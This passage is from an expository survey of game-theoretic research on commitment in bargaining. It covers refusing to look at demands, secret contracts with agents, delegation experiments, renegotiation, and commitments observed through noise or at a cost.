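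| Hidden choice, B looked | 81.8% | 33.7 | 46.6 | 80.3 |
| Late choice, B refused to look | 11.2% | 25.9 | 28.3 | 54.2 |
| Late choice, B looked | 88.8% | 34.6 | 46.3 | 80.9 |
| Benchmark, B always looked | – | 34.6 | 48.9 | 83.5 |

Refusing to look earned B about 15 points more than looking when A could see the refusal, but about 12 points less when A could not. B asked for about 50 points in both cases, so the difference came from A's demands. When A knew that B would not look, A asked for exactly 50 in 343 of 382 cases. When A did not know, A asked for 60 on average, and the two demands were often incompatible, which left both players with nothing.

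The players who chose to look may have differed in other ways from those who refused, so the gaps within each version do not precisely measure the effect of refusing. The hidden-choice figures for refusal are also based on only about 60 decisions. Comparing whole versions avoids self-selection and gives a result in the same direction. In *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, an earlier analysis of the same experiment, Poulsen (2007) calculated that players received 87.4% of the available points when B's choice was visible and 74% when it was hidden.

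Players needed time to learn the value of a visible refusal. When A could see B's choice, fewer than 40% of Bs refused to look in the early rounds, but more than 85% refused by the end. Those who had earned well by refusing were more likely to refuse again. When the choice was hidden, most Bs looked from the start, and refusals settled at around 10%. Poulsen suggests that people start out believing that information is always good. This belief serves them well when their choice is hidden, but they have to unlearn it when A can see whether they looked.

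The late-choice version tested whether the order of events alone matters. B made his choice before A moved in the hidden-choice version and afterwards in the late-choice version. A had the same information in both, so game theory treats them as the same game. Bs refused to look somewhat more often when they chose early, but the difference had disappeared by about the ninth round. A's average demands were almost identical, at 59.9 and 59.5, so committing early without A seeing it gave B no more influence over A than deciding later.

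A's best demand did change with the number of Bs he could expect to refuse to look. A would have earned most by asking for 60 in the benchmark but 50 in the late-choice version, which Poulsen attributes to the 11% of Bs who did not look and mostly asked for 50. If every B who looked had accepted a demand of 60, then 50 would have been the better demand only if more than one in six Bs refused to look. But some Bs who looked turned down 60 too, so a smaller share was enough. The As became only slightly more cautious, however, so the average refuser still lost heavily.

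Bs who had a visible opportunity to commit but did not use it also did worse. When A saw that B had chosen to look, he asked for 63 points on average, against 60 in the benchmark, and B earned 31 instead of 35. In Poulsen's interpretation, A took the decision to look as a sign that B would accept a poor offer. On average A was right to ask for more, since the demand that would have earned him the most rose to 65.

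A bargainer can also choose not to learn of the other side's commitment. Poulsen describes an ultimatum game that he ran with Jonathan Tan, in which responders set the lowest offer they would accept while proposers decided whether to see that minimum. Looking was free, and because the two sides decided simultaneously, refusing to look could not influence the responder. Many proposers still refused and offered half. Among those who did look, many would not give up most of the money even to a responder who had committed to the highest minimum. Responders set higher minimums when proposers could look, but the increase was much smaller than theory predicts.

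### Secret contracts with agents

Bargainers often hire agents to bargain for them. A contract that pays an agent only for a good deal can make him tougher than the principal who hired him would be. If everybody knows the contracts, agents are a powerful means of commitment. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) showed that any Pareto-optimal outcome, one that cannot be improved for one side without hurting the other, can then become the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game between agents. But outsiders rarely see the contract between a principal and an agent.

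Suppose a seller's agent will quote either a low or a high price for building materials. The buyer must decide whether to send a large or a small truck before he hears the price. The table gives the seller's payoff first.

| | Buyer sends a large truck | Buyer sends a small truck |
|---|---|---|
| Agent quotes a low price | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Agent quotes a high price | 4, 0 | 2, 1 |

The seller does better with the high price whichever truck arrives. The buyer expects the high price and sends the small truck, so the seller gets 2. If she could show him a contract that made her agent quote the low price, he would send the large truck and she would get 3.

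Suppose she signs this contract but the buyer cannot see it. If he trusted her and sent the large truck, she could privately rewrite the contract, have her agent quote the high price and get 4. The buyer can work this out, so he sends the small truck whatever she has signed or intends to do. If she keeps to the original contract, she then gets only 1.

*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz 1991) established the general result that contracts the opponent cannot see leave a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes the same as they would be without agents. If the game has only one such outcome, hiring an agent in secret does not change it. The result requires the principal and her agent to have the same preferences over income and effort. Everyone must also know that some contract solves the ordinary problems between them, such as getting the agent to work hard and sharing the risk.

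Katz also observed that these conditions usually fail in practice. A principal may then write a contract only to manage her agent, and the contract can commit him as a side effect. Suppose that sellers in a trade cannot watch their agents work, so they pay them a tenth of the price, and that closing a sale takes effort that an agent values at $300. The agent will refuse any price below $3,000, even if the seller would take $2,500. A buyer who has never seen the contract can still expect this refusal if he knows how the trade pays its agents and why. The buyer can rely on this guess because the seller has her own reasons for paying this way and would not gain by secretly switching contracts.

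### What the opponent can infer from an agent

Katz's equivalence concerns Nash equilibria, so it does not fully settle games where one side moves first. A responder in the ultimatum game would not want to carry out a threat to reject low offers, but an agent might if his pay depended on rejecting them.

Koçkesen and Ok (2002) explored this possibility in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* with a small ultimatum game. The proposer can offer the responder $1 and keep $5, or offer $5 and keep $1. If the responder plays for herself, she accepts either offer, so the proposer offers $1. She can instead hire an agent to respond for her, and the proposer will see the agent but not the contract. A tough contract pays the agent only for rejecting $1 or accepting $5. A weak contract pays the agent for accepting either offer.

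A proposer who meets an agent has to guess whether the agent's contract is weak or tough. If he offers $5, he keeps $1 for certain. If he offers $1, he keeps $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough. He should therefore offer $5 only if he thinks the probability of a tough contract is at least 4/5. The threshold in chicken was only 1/10, because a driver who went straight instead of swerving gained 1 if the other driver swerved but lost 9 if he didn't. The proposer gains $4 from the low offer if the contract is weak and loses only $1 if it is tough, so he needs far stronger evidence before he gives in.

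More than one pattern of behaviour is stable here. If the proposer would assume an unexpected agent had a weak contract, he would offer $1, and the responder would be right not to hire one. If he would assume the contract was tough, he would offer $5, and she should hire an agent with a tough contract if this costs her less than $4 in total.

Koçkesen and Ok argue that the proposer should assume the contract is tough. A responder who hired an agent with a weak contract would get $1 minus the cost of hiring him, but she could have had the whole dollar by playing for herself. She must therefore have hired him hoping for more, and only a tough contract gives the proposer a reason to offer more. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction, because the proposer infers the hidden contract from the responder's visible decision to hire an agent. Using a refined equilibrium concept that builds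 in this inference, Koçkesen and Ok proved that in a broad class of sequential games, a player will always hire an agent if the cost is low enough and the player can gain from a threat that he would not carry out himself.

A serious argument against this inference is that once the responder has decided to hire an agent, a weak contract never does worse than a tough one. Both bring her the same amount if the proposer offers $5, but if he offers $1, the weak contract brings her a dollar and the tough one brings nothing. Looking never did worse for B in Copenhagen when his choice was hidden, for the same reason. A proposer who reasons this way will expect a weak contract and offer $1. Koçkesen and Ok acknowledge that the equilibrium with a tough agent does not survive the repeated removal of weakly dominated strategies. It survives if there is even a tiny chance that the proposer will see the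 contract, because the responder then has something to gain from making it tough.

Forward induction is also more convincing in the model than in many real negotiations. Koçkesen and Ok assume that the agent does nothing but make decisions, so the proposer can rule out any other motive for hiring him. In practice, people also hire lawyers and brokers for their knowledge or to save time, so an opponent can't infer from a lawyer's presence alone that she has orders to be tough.

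In *Unobserved Delegation*, Fershtman and Kalai (1997) showed that a player can sometimes do better by using an agent than by playing the game himself, even if nobody else can see the agent's contract. The potential benefit depends on whether the principal gives the agent a pay scheme or a strategy that he must follow, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the opponent is to observe the delegation. Repetition could help because an opponent who has watched an agent reject several poor offers has some evidence about the agent's contract.

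Koçkesen and Ok let only one side hire an agent. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* extends the analysis to sequential games in which both sides can sign secret contracts. These contracts can again support outcomes that rest on threats the players would not carry out themselves. But the opponent may not expect the threat the committer wants him to expect.

### Delegates in the laboratory

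Experiments can help show what opponents assume about a contract they cannot see. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) studied this with an ultimatum game in which one side, the principal, bargained through a delegate. The principal set a pay scheme based on how much money the delegate brought back, and could not renegotiate it. The pay came from a separate budget, so hiring the delegate did not reduce the principal's earnings from the bargain. A delegate who failed to reach a deal earned nothing.

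When the proposer could see the pay scheme, delegation raised responders' share of the money to 48.8%, from 39.2% when they played for themselves, and lowered proposers' share from 49.2% to 39.4%. In theory, a responder could have taken almost everything by paying her delegate only if he returned with the largest possible share, but none chose that scheme. Responders in Chlaß and Miettinen's Jena experiment were similarly reluctant to make full use of a visible minimum.

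When the proposer could not see the pay scheme, delegation reduced the responder's share. Fershtman and Gneezy found that proposers expected a delegate to be more willing than his principal to accept a tough offer. This was reasonable because a delegate who rejected an offer lost his own pay. Katz's result implies that a hidden contract should make no difference, and forward induction implies that it should help. In this experiment it hurt the responder, because proposers had to guess the delegate's incentives and guessed that he would give in.

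The experiment was not a fair test of forward induction, however. Koçkesen and Ok point out that Fershtman and Gneezy defined the delegation game differently, and a player with a delegate could not choose to play for himself, so the proposer could not infer that the responder had hired the delegate for a purpose. The participants also played only once. In Copenhagen, most players needed many rounds to make good use of even a visible commitment, so more experienced proposers might have judged delegates differently.

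Proposers also gained from using delegates, even though their take-it-or-leave-it offers should already have committed them. When hiring a delegate was optional, 75% of proposers hired one. Fershtman and Gneezy concluded that the delegate served as a kind of hostage. Rejecting a low offer would punish the delegate as well as the proposer, so responders were less willing to reject it. Proposers exploited this by having their delegates make lower offers.

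A proposer who would benefit from having a delegate may be tempted to pretend that he has one. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports on an ultimatum game in which the proposer could hand the decision to a third party or make it himself and blame the third party. The responder could not check who had decided, but the proposer could send her a message about it. A significant number of proposers claimed to have delegated decisions they had made themselves. A responder who knows this has reason to doubt even true claims of delegation, because she learns little from a message that an uncommitted proposer could also send.

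### Renegotiation after the offer

A contract that the principal and her agent cannot rewrite before the opponent moves may still fail if they can rewrite it afterwards. Suppose the responder in Koçkesen and Ok's game has hired an agent with a tough contract, and the proposer offers $1 anyway. If the agent rejects the offer, the responder gets nothing. If she and the agent cancel the contract and accept, they have an extra dollar to share. Both can gain, so they will do this if renegotiation is free. A proposer who foresees this will offer $1.

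Koçkesen and Ok conclude that a contract cannot serve as a commitment if the principal and agent have the same information and can renegotiate at any point for free. This holds even if the proposer saw the original contract, because he expects them to replace it. The commitment can survive if renegotiation costs something. In this game, the responder and her agent would gain only a dollar by changing the contract after a low offer. If changing it costs at least a dollar, they have no reason to do so, and hiring a tough agent remains an equilibrium as long as the total cost of hiring him is below $4.

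The third party's ignorance can also preserve the commitment. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) shows this in an ultimatum game where a low offer is worth 1 to the responder and a high offer is worth 3. The responder bargains for herself but first signs a contract with a third party, such as a bank. Suppose the bank requires an expected payment of 0.5. She agrees to pay the bank 0.5 if she accepts an offer, and the bank agrees to pay her 0.5 if she rejects one. The bank can see whether she accepts but not what the proposer offered.

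If she accepts a low offer, she gets 1 and pays 0.5, which leaves her with 0.5. She gets the same amount from the bank if she rejects it, so she is willing to reject. She prefers to accept a high offer, which leaves her with 2.5. The proposer expects this and makes the high offer.

After a low offer, she and the bank would both like to change the contract. She could propose to accept the offer and pay the bank 0.25. This would leave her with 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the bank would gain 0.25 instead of losing 0.5. But she would also like to pay 0.25 instead of 0.5 after a high offer, when she was going to accept anyway. The bank cannot tell whether the offer was low or high. If it suspects that the offer was high, it will refuse to change the contract, and her commitment will survive.

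This solution does not work in every game. In another of Gerratana and Koçkesen's examples, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, and an ignorant third party does not preserve the commitment. Even in the ultimatum game, the solution works only if the proposer's move remains impossible to verify. If the parties could prove later what he had offered, they could agree on a new contract that applied only to low offers, and the commitment would fail.

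Private information about the committer herself is another obstacle to renegotiation. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, an established firm wants to deter a competitor from entering its market. The competitor would gain 2 if the firm accommodated it and lose 1 if the firm fought. Only the established firm knows whether its costs are high or low, and with high costs it gains more by accommodating. A contract that commits it to fight in both cases will not survive renegotiation, because the high-cost firm must end up accommodating. If the contract can still make the low-cost firm fight, the commitment works only if the competitor already believes strongly enough, as in chicken, and here it must put the probability of low costs above 2/3 to stay out.

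A principal who bargains repeatedly may keep to a contract to protect her reputation. Cai and Cont (2001), in *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, discuss American car dealers, who commonly pay their sales staff 25–30% of the profit on each car, calculated from the invoice price. Manufacturers later refund part of that price, so the dealer's real cost is lower. A salesman has no reason to sell below the invoice price, even when the dealer would still make money. A dealer with only one car to sell might make an exception for a stubborn customer, but one with many salesmen and customers has more to lose if people learn that it makes exceptions.

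Cai and Cont's model assumes that buyers can see the salesman's contract and that nobody can renegotiate it. Even then, a minimum price loses some sales, because the seller sets it before she knows what the buyer is willing to pay. In one numerical example, the salesman and the buyer fail to agree 39% of the time, which wastes about 16% of the gains from trade. The seller still earns over 65% more than she would without using the contract strategically. Free renegotiation would recover many of the lost sales, but buyers who expected it would have less reason to pay more than the lowest price the seller would accept.

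Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2025), in *Mediated Renegotiation*, propose creating the necessary ignorance deliberately, through a mediator that gives the parties to a contract extra private information so that they become unwilling to renegotiate it. A smart contract, a program that runs on a public blockchain, can serve as the mediator, so the parties do not need to trust a third person. The design addresses renegotiation between a principal and an agent, without an outside opponent. A bargainer who used it to back a threat would still have to let her opponent know, before he chose, that the contract existed and what it would make her do.

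## When the commitment is seen through noise or at a cost

Most opponents learn something about a commitment, but their information may be wrong, or they may have to pay for it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first mover's advantage, so a commitment that the opponent sees with 99% accuracy may be worth much less than one he sees perfectly.

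### Bagwell's example

The example comes from the theory of competition between two firms. The committer can commit to a large output, or hold back and produce an ordinary amount. The opponent can yield by producing little, or resist by producing an ordinary amount. The committer's payoff is listed first.

| | Opponent yields | Opponent resists |
|---|---|---|
| Committer commits | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Committer holds back | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

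Whatever the opponent does, the committer earns 1 more by holding back than by committing. If they choose simultaneously, she holds back, he resists, and each gets 4. If he sees her choice before making his own, he yields when she commits, which gives him 2 instead of 1, and resists when she holds back, which gives him 4 instead of 3. She therefore commits and gets 5. Being able to see her choice raises her payoff by 1 and lowers his by 2.

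Now suppose he receives a report of her choice, and one report in a hundred is wrong. If he is certain that she will commit, he assumes any report that she held back is wrong and yields anyway. But if he yields regardless of the report, she can hold back and collect 6. The commitment outcome is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

He does not have to be completely certain for this to happen. Suppose he is 99.9% sure beforehand that she will commit, and then gets a 99% accurate report that she did not. He should still think it about 91% likely that she did. The odds become even only if his initial confidence is 99%, the same as the report's accuracy. If he is more confident than that, he does better to ignore the report.

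He might instead plan to act on every report as if it were true. She would then earn 4.98 on average by committing and 4.02 by holding back, so she would commit. But if he knows she will commit, he also knows that any report that she held back is false, so he has no reason to act on it. The only pure-strategy equilibrium left (one in which nobody chooses at random) is the one from the simultaneous game. She holds back, he resists whatever he hears, and both get 4.

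Bagwell's theorem extends this to other two-player games. If the opponent has a single best reply to each action and every report can follow every action, the game with noise has exactly the same pure-strategy equilibria as the game in which both sides choose at once. If the only possible mistake were to report a commitment that she had never made, a report that she held back would prove that she did. He could safely resist after hearing it, so she would average only 4.02 by holding back, and the commitment would survive. The damaging error is therefore to report no commitment when she has made one, because this possibility lets him attribute a report that she held back to a mistake.

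### A committer who sometimes holds back

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. They showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the commitment outcome when the noise is small.

When reports are 99% accurate, the committer in this equilibrium commits with probability 0.99. She holds back as often as reports err, so a report that she held back is equally likely to be true or false. This makes the opponent indifferent between yielding and resisting, and he yields after 49% of such reports. He always yields after a report that she committed.

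If she commits, he yields 99.49% of the time, and she earns 3 + 2 × 0.9949, or about 4.99. If she holds back, he yields 49.49% of the time, and she earns 4 + 2 × 0.4949, which is also about 4.99. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, and the noise lowers her payoff by only 0.01.

When the error rate is e, she commits with probability 1 − e, and he yields to a contrary report with probability (1 − 4e)/(2 − 4e). She then earns 5 − e/(1 − 2e).

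| Accuracy of reports | She commits | He yields to a contrary report | She earns | He earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 49% | 4.99 | 2.01 |
| 90% | 90% | 37.5% | 4.88 | 2.10 |
| 75% | 75% | 0% | 4.50 | 2.25 |

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria of this example at many levels of accuracy and confirmed that the one with frequent commitment exists down to 75%. At 99% there are three equilibria: the one with frequent commitment, Bagwell's, and one in which she commits only one time in a hundred and earns about 4.01. The dispute is therefore about which equilibrium to expect.

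Van Damme and Hurkens constructed a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the mixed equilibrium with frequent commitment. In its favour, this equilibrium changes gradually as the noise disappears, whereas Bagwell's prediction jumps from 4 to 5 when accuracy reaches 100%. But in the mixed equilibrium the committer earns the same whatever she does, so she has no positive reason to hold back exactly one time in a hundred. Bagwell's equilibrium is strict, meaning each player would lose by departing from it.

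Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, asked where players would end up if they learned from experience instead of reasoning to an equilibrium. In their models, large populations of committers and opponents gradually shift towards whichever strategies have been earning more. The commitment outcome is more stable than Bagwell's equilibrium when there is no noise. With noise, a population that starts close enough to Bagwell's equilibrium moves to it, and the range of starting points that lead there doesn't shrink to nothing as reports become more accurate.

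Near the other equilibrium, the population may cycle. When almost every committer commits, opponents who ignore reports to the contrary do slightly better than those who heed them. As more opponents ignore the reports, committers start to do better by not committing. Once enough of them stop committing, opponents do better by heeding the reports again, and commitment returns. Under the standard version of these dynamics, the cycles neither shrink nor grow.

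Oechssler and Schlag also studied finite populations in which players occasionally experiment at random. If experiments are rare and the population is larger than 1 divided by the error rate (100 people at 99% accuracy), the population spends nearly all its time without commitment. Only one process they examined always led to commitment. In that process, players keep adjusting towards the best reply to what everyone else is currently doing, which Oechssler and Schlag thought required an unrealistic amount of information.

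Attempts to extend van Damme and Hurkens's result have had mixed success. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that with any number of players, at least one outcome of the perfectly observed game survives small noise, except in some games where payoffs happen to coincide. Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, found a plausible setting where no mixed equilibrium comes close to the outcome under perfect observation. In that setting, the committer has to buy an essential input from a supplier who sets the price. Noise may therefore do more to undermine a firm's commitment when the firm has to buy what it needs to commit.

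### What people do with unreliable reports

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Their game had the same structure as his example, with payoffs between 0.80 and 6.40 German marks. They chose payoffs that never gave both players the same amount, so that a preference for equal splits could not explain the results.

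In the noisy versions, the committer wrote her choice on a sticker and stuck it inside an envelope. She drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the experimenters wrote a true or false report of her choice on the outside. The opponent read the report, wrote down his own choice and only then opened the envelope. Each player had a new partner every round. Forty students played each five-round version, and another 22 played ten rounds with 10% noise.

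| Chance of a false report | Committed in first round | Committed in last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's prediction has some support in the first round with 10% noise, when most committers held back, but it fails after that. In the ten-round session, all eight who held back in the first round committed in the second, although four of them had just earned the highest possible payoff. With 1% noise, nearly everyone was committing by the end.

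When the report indicated a commitment, opponents resisted in only 16 of 212 cases (7.5%), compared with 10.4% under perfect observation. Opponents seem to have treated the report as the action itself, and committers learned this.

If opponents believe every report, committing is the better choice as long as fewer than a quarter of reports are false, so the committers were responding sensibly. It is less clear whether the students had found van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium. That equilibrium predicts that 90% of committers will commit when the noise is 10%, and the observed 9 of 11 is statistically compatible with that. But it also predicts that opponents will disbelieve many contrary reports, and experienced players received too few of these to test this. Simple trust in reports explains the results about as well. The experiment is therefore better evidence against Bagwell's prediction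 than for any particular alternative.

### Reasons to believe a contrary report

Trusting a report can be reasonable. The opponent in Bagwell's example should act on a report that contradicts his expectations whenever he thinks committers hold back more often than reports err. Bagwell's equilibrium reasoning rules this out by assuming he is certain of what the committer will do.

In a 1999 model by the economist Giovanni Maggi, the committer has private information about her own situation, such as her costs. The opponent may know what each kind of committer would do, but he doesn't know which kind he faces. He therefore can't be certain what she has committed to, and he can learn something from a noisy report of it.

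Suppose we extend Bagwell's example so that 5% of committers always commit, because a large output suits them anyway, and another 5% never do, because it would cost them too much. The remaining 90% have the payoffs in the table, and reports are 99% accurate. If that 90% commit, 95% of all committers do. The probability of a true report of no commitment is then 0.05 × 0.99, and the probability of a false one is 0.95 × 0.01. Such a report is therefore about 84% likely to be true, so the opponent should resist.

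If the ordinary committers all held back, a report of commitment would be 84% likely to be true, and the opponent should yield to it. He therefore follows the report whether ordinary committers all commit or all hold back, so an ordinary committer earns 4.98 by committing and 4.02 by holding back. Commitment is now her only equilibrium choice, and nobody has to choose at random.

Maggi's own result is similar. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) report in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* that when the noise is small, every equilibrium comes close to the outcome under perfect observation, except that a range of committers may all choose the same action. Mistakes can have the same effect as private information. Oechssler and Schlag cite a result by Adolph that commitment becomes effective again if players sometimes slip when carrying out their choices. A committer who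 slips 5% of the time gives her opponent the same reason to take a 99% accurate report seriously.

A message that may get lost is also less harmful than one that may be false. Suppose the opponent learns the committer's true choice with probability p and otherwise hears nothing, and the committer doesn't know which will happen. If he yields when he hears nothing, she gets 5 by committing and an average of 6 − 2p by holding back, so she commits if p is at least one half. A message that arrives six times in ten can therefore support a pure-strategy commitment, because the opponent knows that any message he receives is true. A report that always arrives but is only 99% accurate cannot, because he can explain it away as an error.

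The threshold depends on the payoffs. In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's example, the commitment works fully when the opponent sees it at least three quarters of the time and fails when he sees it less than two thirds. They cite two experiments in which first movers gained more as the chance of observation rose, roughly as theory predicts.

### When looking costs something

An opponent can sometimes find out exactly what the committer has done, but only by paying a lawyer or an inspector. In 2004 the economist Felix Várdy showed that even a tiny fee like this removes the benefit of commitment from every pure-strategy equilibrium. If the opponent is sure that the committer will bind herself, he has nothing to learn and doesn't pay to check. She knows he won't check, so she doesn't bind herself.

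Mixed strategies again solve the problem. Suppose that looking costs 0.01 in Bagwell's example. The opponent gains from looking only if she has held back, because he can then resist and get 4 instead of 3. If she holds back one time in a hundred, his average gain from looking is 0.01, which equals the cost. If he looks half the time, she averages 5 by holding back (4 when he looks and 6 when he doesn't). She also gets 5 by committing, so she keeps the whole benefit of the commitment.

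If the fee is higher, she must hold back more often to make looking worthwhile for her opponent. But once she holds back more than half the time, an opponent who hasn't looked will resist anyway, so looking becomes less useful to him. Looking is never worth more than 0.5 to him, so if the fee is above 0.5 he never looks, and the only remaining outcome is the one without commitment.

In *The Fragility of Commitment*, Morgan and Várdy (2013) found that in many standard games, even a small fee for observing the commitment gives both sides the payoffs they would get if the opponent could observe nothing. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain that this holds when the players choose from a continuous range, such as any quantity of output, and the payoffs meet regularity conditions that rule out mixed equilibria.

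Suppose two firms produce at no cost and sell at a price of 12 minus their total output. If they choose simultaneously, each produces 4 and earns 16. If the first firm can commit to an output that the second sees before choosing, the first produces 6, the second produces 3, and the first earns 18. Now suppose the second firm must pay a fee to see the first firm's output. If it expected 6, it would produce 3 without paying. The first firm would then do better to cut its output to 4.5 and earn 20.25, so the commitment fails.

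The second firm would pay to see the first firm's output only if that output varied at random. But for any given chance that the second firm looks, one particular quantity maximizes the first firm's expected profit, so the first firm always chooses it. The second firm can work out that quantity without paying, so it doesn't look, and both firms produce 4, however small the fee.

Rudolf Kerschbamer and Tanja Hörtnagl object that these results require the opponent to have no doubt about what the committer will do. Real opponents are unsure of a committer's rationality, preferences and beliefs, so they have a reason to look. Morgan and Várdy's own findings give the objection some support, because the value of commitment returns when they replace full rationality with models such as quantal-response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would reduce their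 payoff more.

Some doubt is always present outside a model, but it protects the commitment only if it is large enough to outweigh the noise or the fee. In Bagwell's example, an opponent who thinks there is a 2% chance that she held back will pay up to 0.02 to look, but not 0.05. He will act on a contrary report that is wrong 1% of the time, but not on one that is wrong 5% of the time.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also argue that when the opponent sees the commitment through noise or must pay a fee to see it, committing can benefit the committer only if the information has positive value to the opponent. This is slightly too strong for Bagwell's noisy example. In the equilibrium with frequent commitment, the opponent earns 2.01 whether he uses the reports or ignores them and always yields, so the reports are worth nothing to him. The committer still earns 4.99 because the opponent acts on some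 of the reports.

An opponent may also be able to choose how closely to observe a commitment. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, studied rivals who spend effort to win a prize, where the second mover can buy a more or less precise signal of the first mover's effort. The game has a mixed equilibrium in which commitment keeps its full value and the first mover earns more than if observation were free and perfect. So Morgan and Várdy's result depends partly on how the opponent gets his information.

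Morgan and Várdy tested costly observation in an earlier laboratory experiment, published in 2004. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that commitment kept its value when the cost of observing it was low but lost it when the cost was high. This result is more consistent with an opponent who is moderately unsure what the committer will do than with one who is certain.

### Refusing to look

The opponent in Bagwell's example gets 2 when he can see the commitment and 4 when he can't, so being unable to see it is worth 2 to him, as long as the committer knows he can't. Schelling's bargainer whom everyone knows to be out of reach has the same protection, because the other side gains nothing by binding itself to a demand that he won't hear about in time.

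The opponent is harmed by the committer's knowledge that he will look to see whether she has committed. Once she has chosen, looking can only help him, so he will be tempted to look secretly. If she thinks that he will find out more than half the time, she will commit anyway, by the same calculation as for lost messages. For example, a buyer who announces that he is leaving for the mountains gains little if the seller expects him to telephone his office every evening.

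If the committer doesn't know that the opponent cannot see her commitment, she may commit while he resists, which leaves him with 1 instead of 2. A high fee for looking can protect him more dependably, provided both sides know about it. If the fee is above 0.5, he would not look even in secret, so she has no reason to commit.

The players in Poulsen and Roos's experiment who openly refused to look at a demand were using this protection, and more players refused as they gained practice. In the ultimatum game where many proposers turned down free information about the responder's minimum, more proposers looked over time (Poulsen and Tan, 2007, *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game*). Experience moved people towards the theoretically best choice in both experiments, which was to refuse to look in the first and to look in the second.

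*Can Information Backfire?* (Poulsen and Tan, 2004), an earlier report on this research, found that the option to look at the responder's minimum still lowered proposers' average earnings and raised responders', though by less than theory predicts. A responder who expects proposers to look has a reason to set a high minimum, and a single proposer cannot change that expectation by declining to look.

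Poulsen (2007) reached a similar conclusion in *Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game*, using a model of how such behaviour evolves. Responders obtain a larger share when information about their minimums is more reliable and cheaper. Each proposer wants good information about the responder he is facing, but proposers as a group would earn more if none of them could get it.

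## When red lines and claims are seen only roughly

Bagwell's committer either commits or holds back, and the opponent may mistake one for the other. In many disputes, the opponent is instead unsure of a quantity, such as how much the committer has taken. A government may see a neighbour building on a disputed reef without knowing whether the building is a shelter or the start of a naval base. *Salami Tactics* (2021) calls such a move a fait accompli, meaning a deliberate change to the status quo without the opponent's consent. It can work as a commitment because the committer has already taken her share when the opponent chooses whether to accept the change or try to reverse it.

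*Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2023) adapts the ultimatum game to claims that are seen only roughly. A claimant takes a share x of a pie worth 1. The responder sees a noisy signal of x and then accepts or fights. If he accepts, she gets x and he gets 1 − x. If he fights, both get nothing. Any signal can follow any claim, so the responder can never be certain from the signal how much she has taken.

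The claimant can also take more than the whole pie, up to some limit M. Accepting a claim of 1.2 would leave the responder with −0.2, so he would rather fight. A base on the reef might be worth fighting over if it also threatened the responder's coast. Both players know each other's payoffs, so only the size of the claim is in doubt.

### Why the claimant takes exactly the whole pie

The responder cannot always accept in equilibrium. If he did, the claimant would take M, and the responder would do better to fight.

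Suppose instead that she takes 0.9 and he expects this. Accepting gives him 0.1 whatever signal he sees, so he blames a bad signal on the noise and always accepts. She would then gain by taking more. The same argument rules out every claim below 1, and he would always fight any claim he knew was above 1.

She also cannot keep him guessing by choosing her claim at random. If she did, a higher signal would suggest a larger claim, so he would accept if the signal was no higher than some cutoff and fight otherwise. But under Wolitzky's assumptions about the noise, one claim is better for her than any other against a given cutoff, so she would have no reason to randomise.

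The only claim he can ever accept in equilibrium is therefore exactly 1. It leaves him with nothing whether he accepts or fights, so he is willing to accept after good signals and fight after bad ones. He must fight often enough to stop her from taking more than 1, but not so often that she would do better to take less. (The game also has equilibria in which he always fights and she, expecting a fight anyway, takes too much.)

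To find the cutoff, let F(s|x) be the probability of a signal of s or lower when the claim is x. If the responder accepts signals up to s\*, the claimant expects to earn x times F(s\*|x). A slightly larger claim earns her more when he accepts but makes him less likely to accept. These effects balance at x = 1 when

F(s\*|1) + Fₓ(s\*|1) = 0,

where Fₓ is the rate at which F changes as the claim grows, which is negative.

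Suppose the signal equals the claim plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation θ. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which the cutoff exceeds the claim, so z = (s\* − 1)/θ. The condition becomes

φ(z) / Φ(z) = θ,

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z and Φ is the area to its left. The responder accepts with probability Φ(z) and otherwise fights.

| Standard deviation of the noise | z | Cutoff signal | Chance of a fight |
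|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.72 | 1.03 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.69 | 1.17 | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 1.26 | 30% |
| 1 | −0.30 | 0.70 | 62% |

With a standard deviation of 0.1, the claimant earns about 0.95 on average by taking the whole pie. If she took only 0.9, the chance of a fight would fall to 0.4%, but she would earn 0.90. If she took 1.1, her opponent would fight about a quarter of the time and she would earn 0.83.

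These fights are wasteful, because if the claimant could take 0.99 and prove it, the responder would accept and both would gain. The responder gets nothing however clear the signal is, so only the claimant loses from the noise, and she would always like him to see her claim more clearly. As the noise disappears, so do the fights, and the result approaches that of the ordinary ultimatum game.

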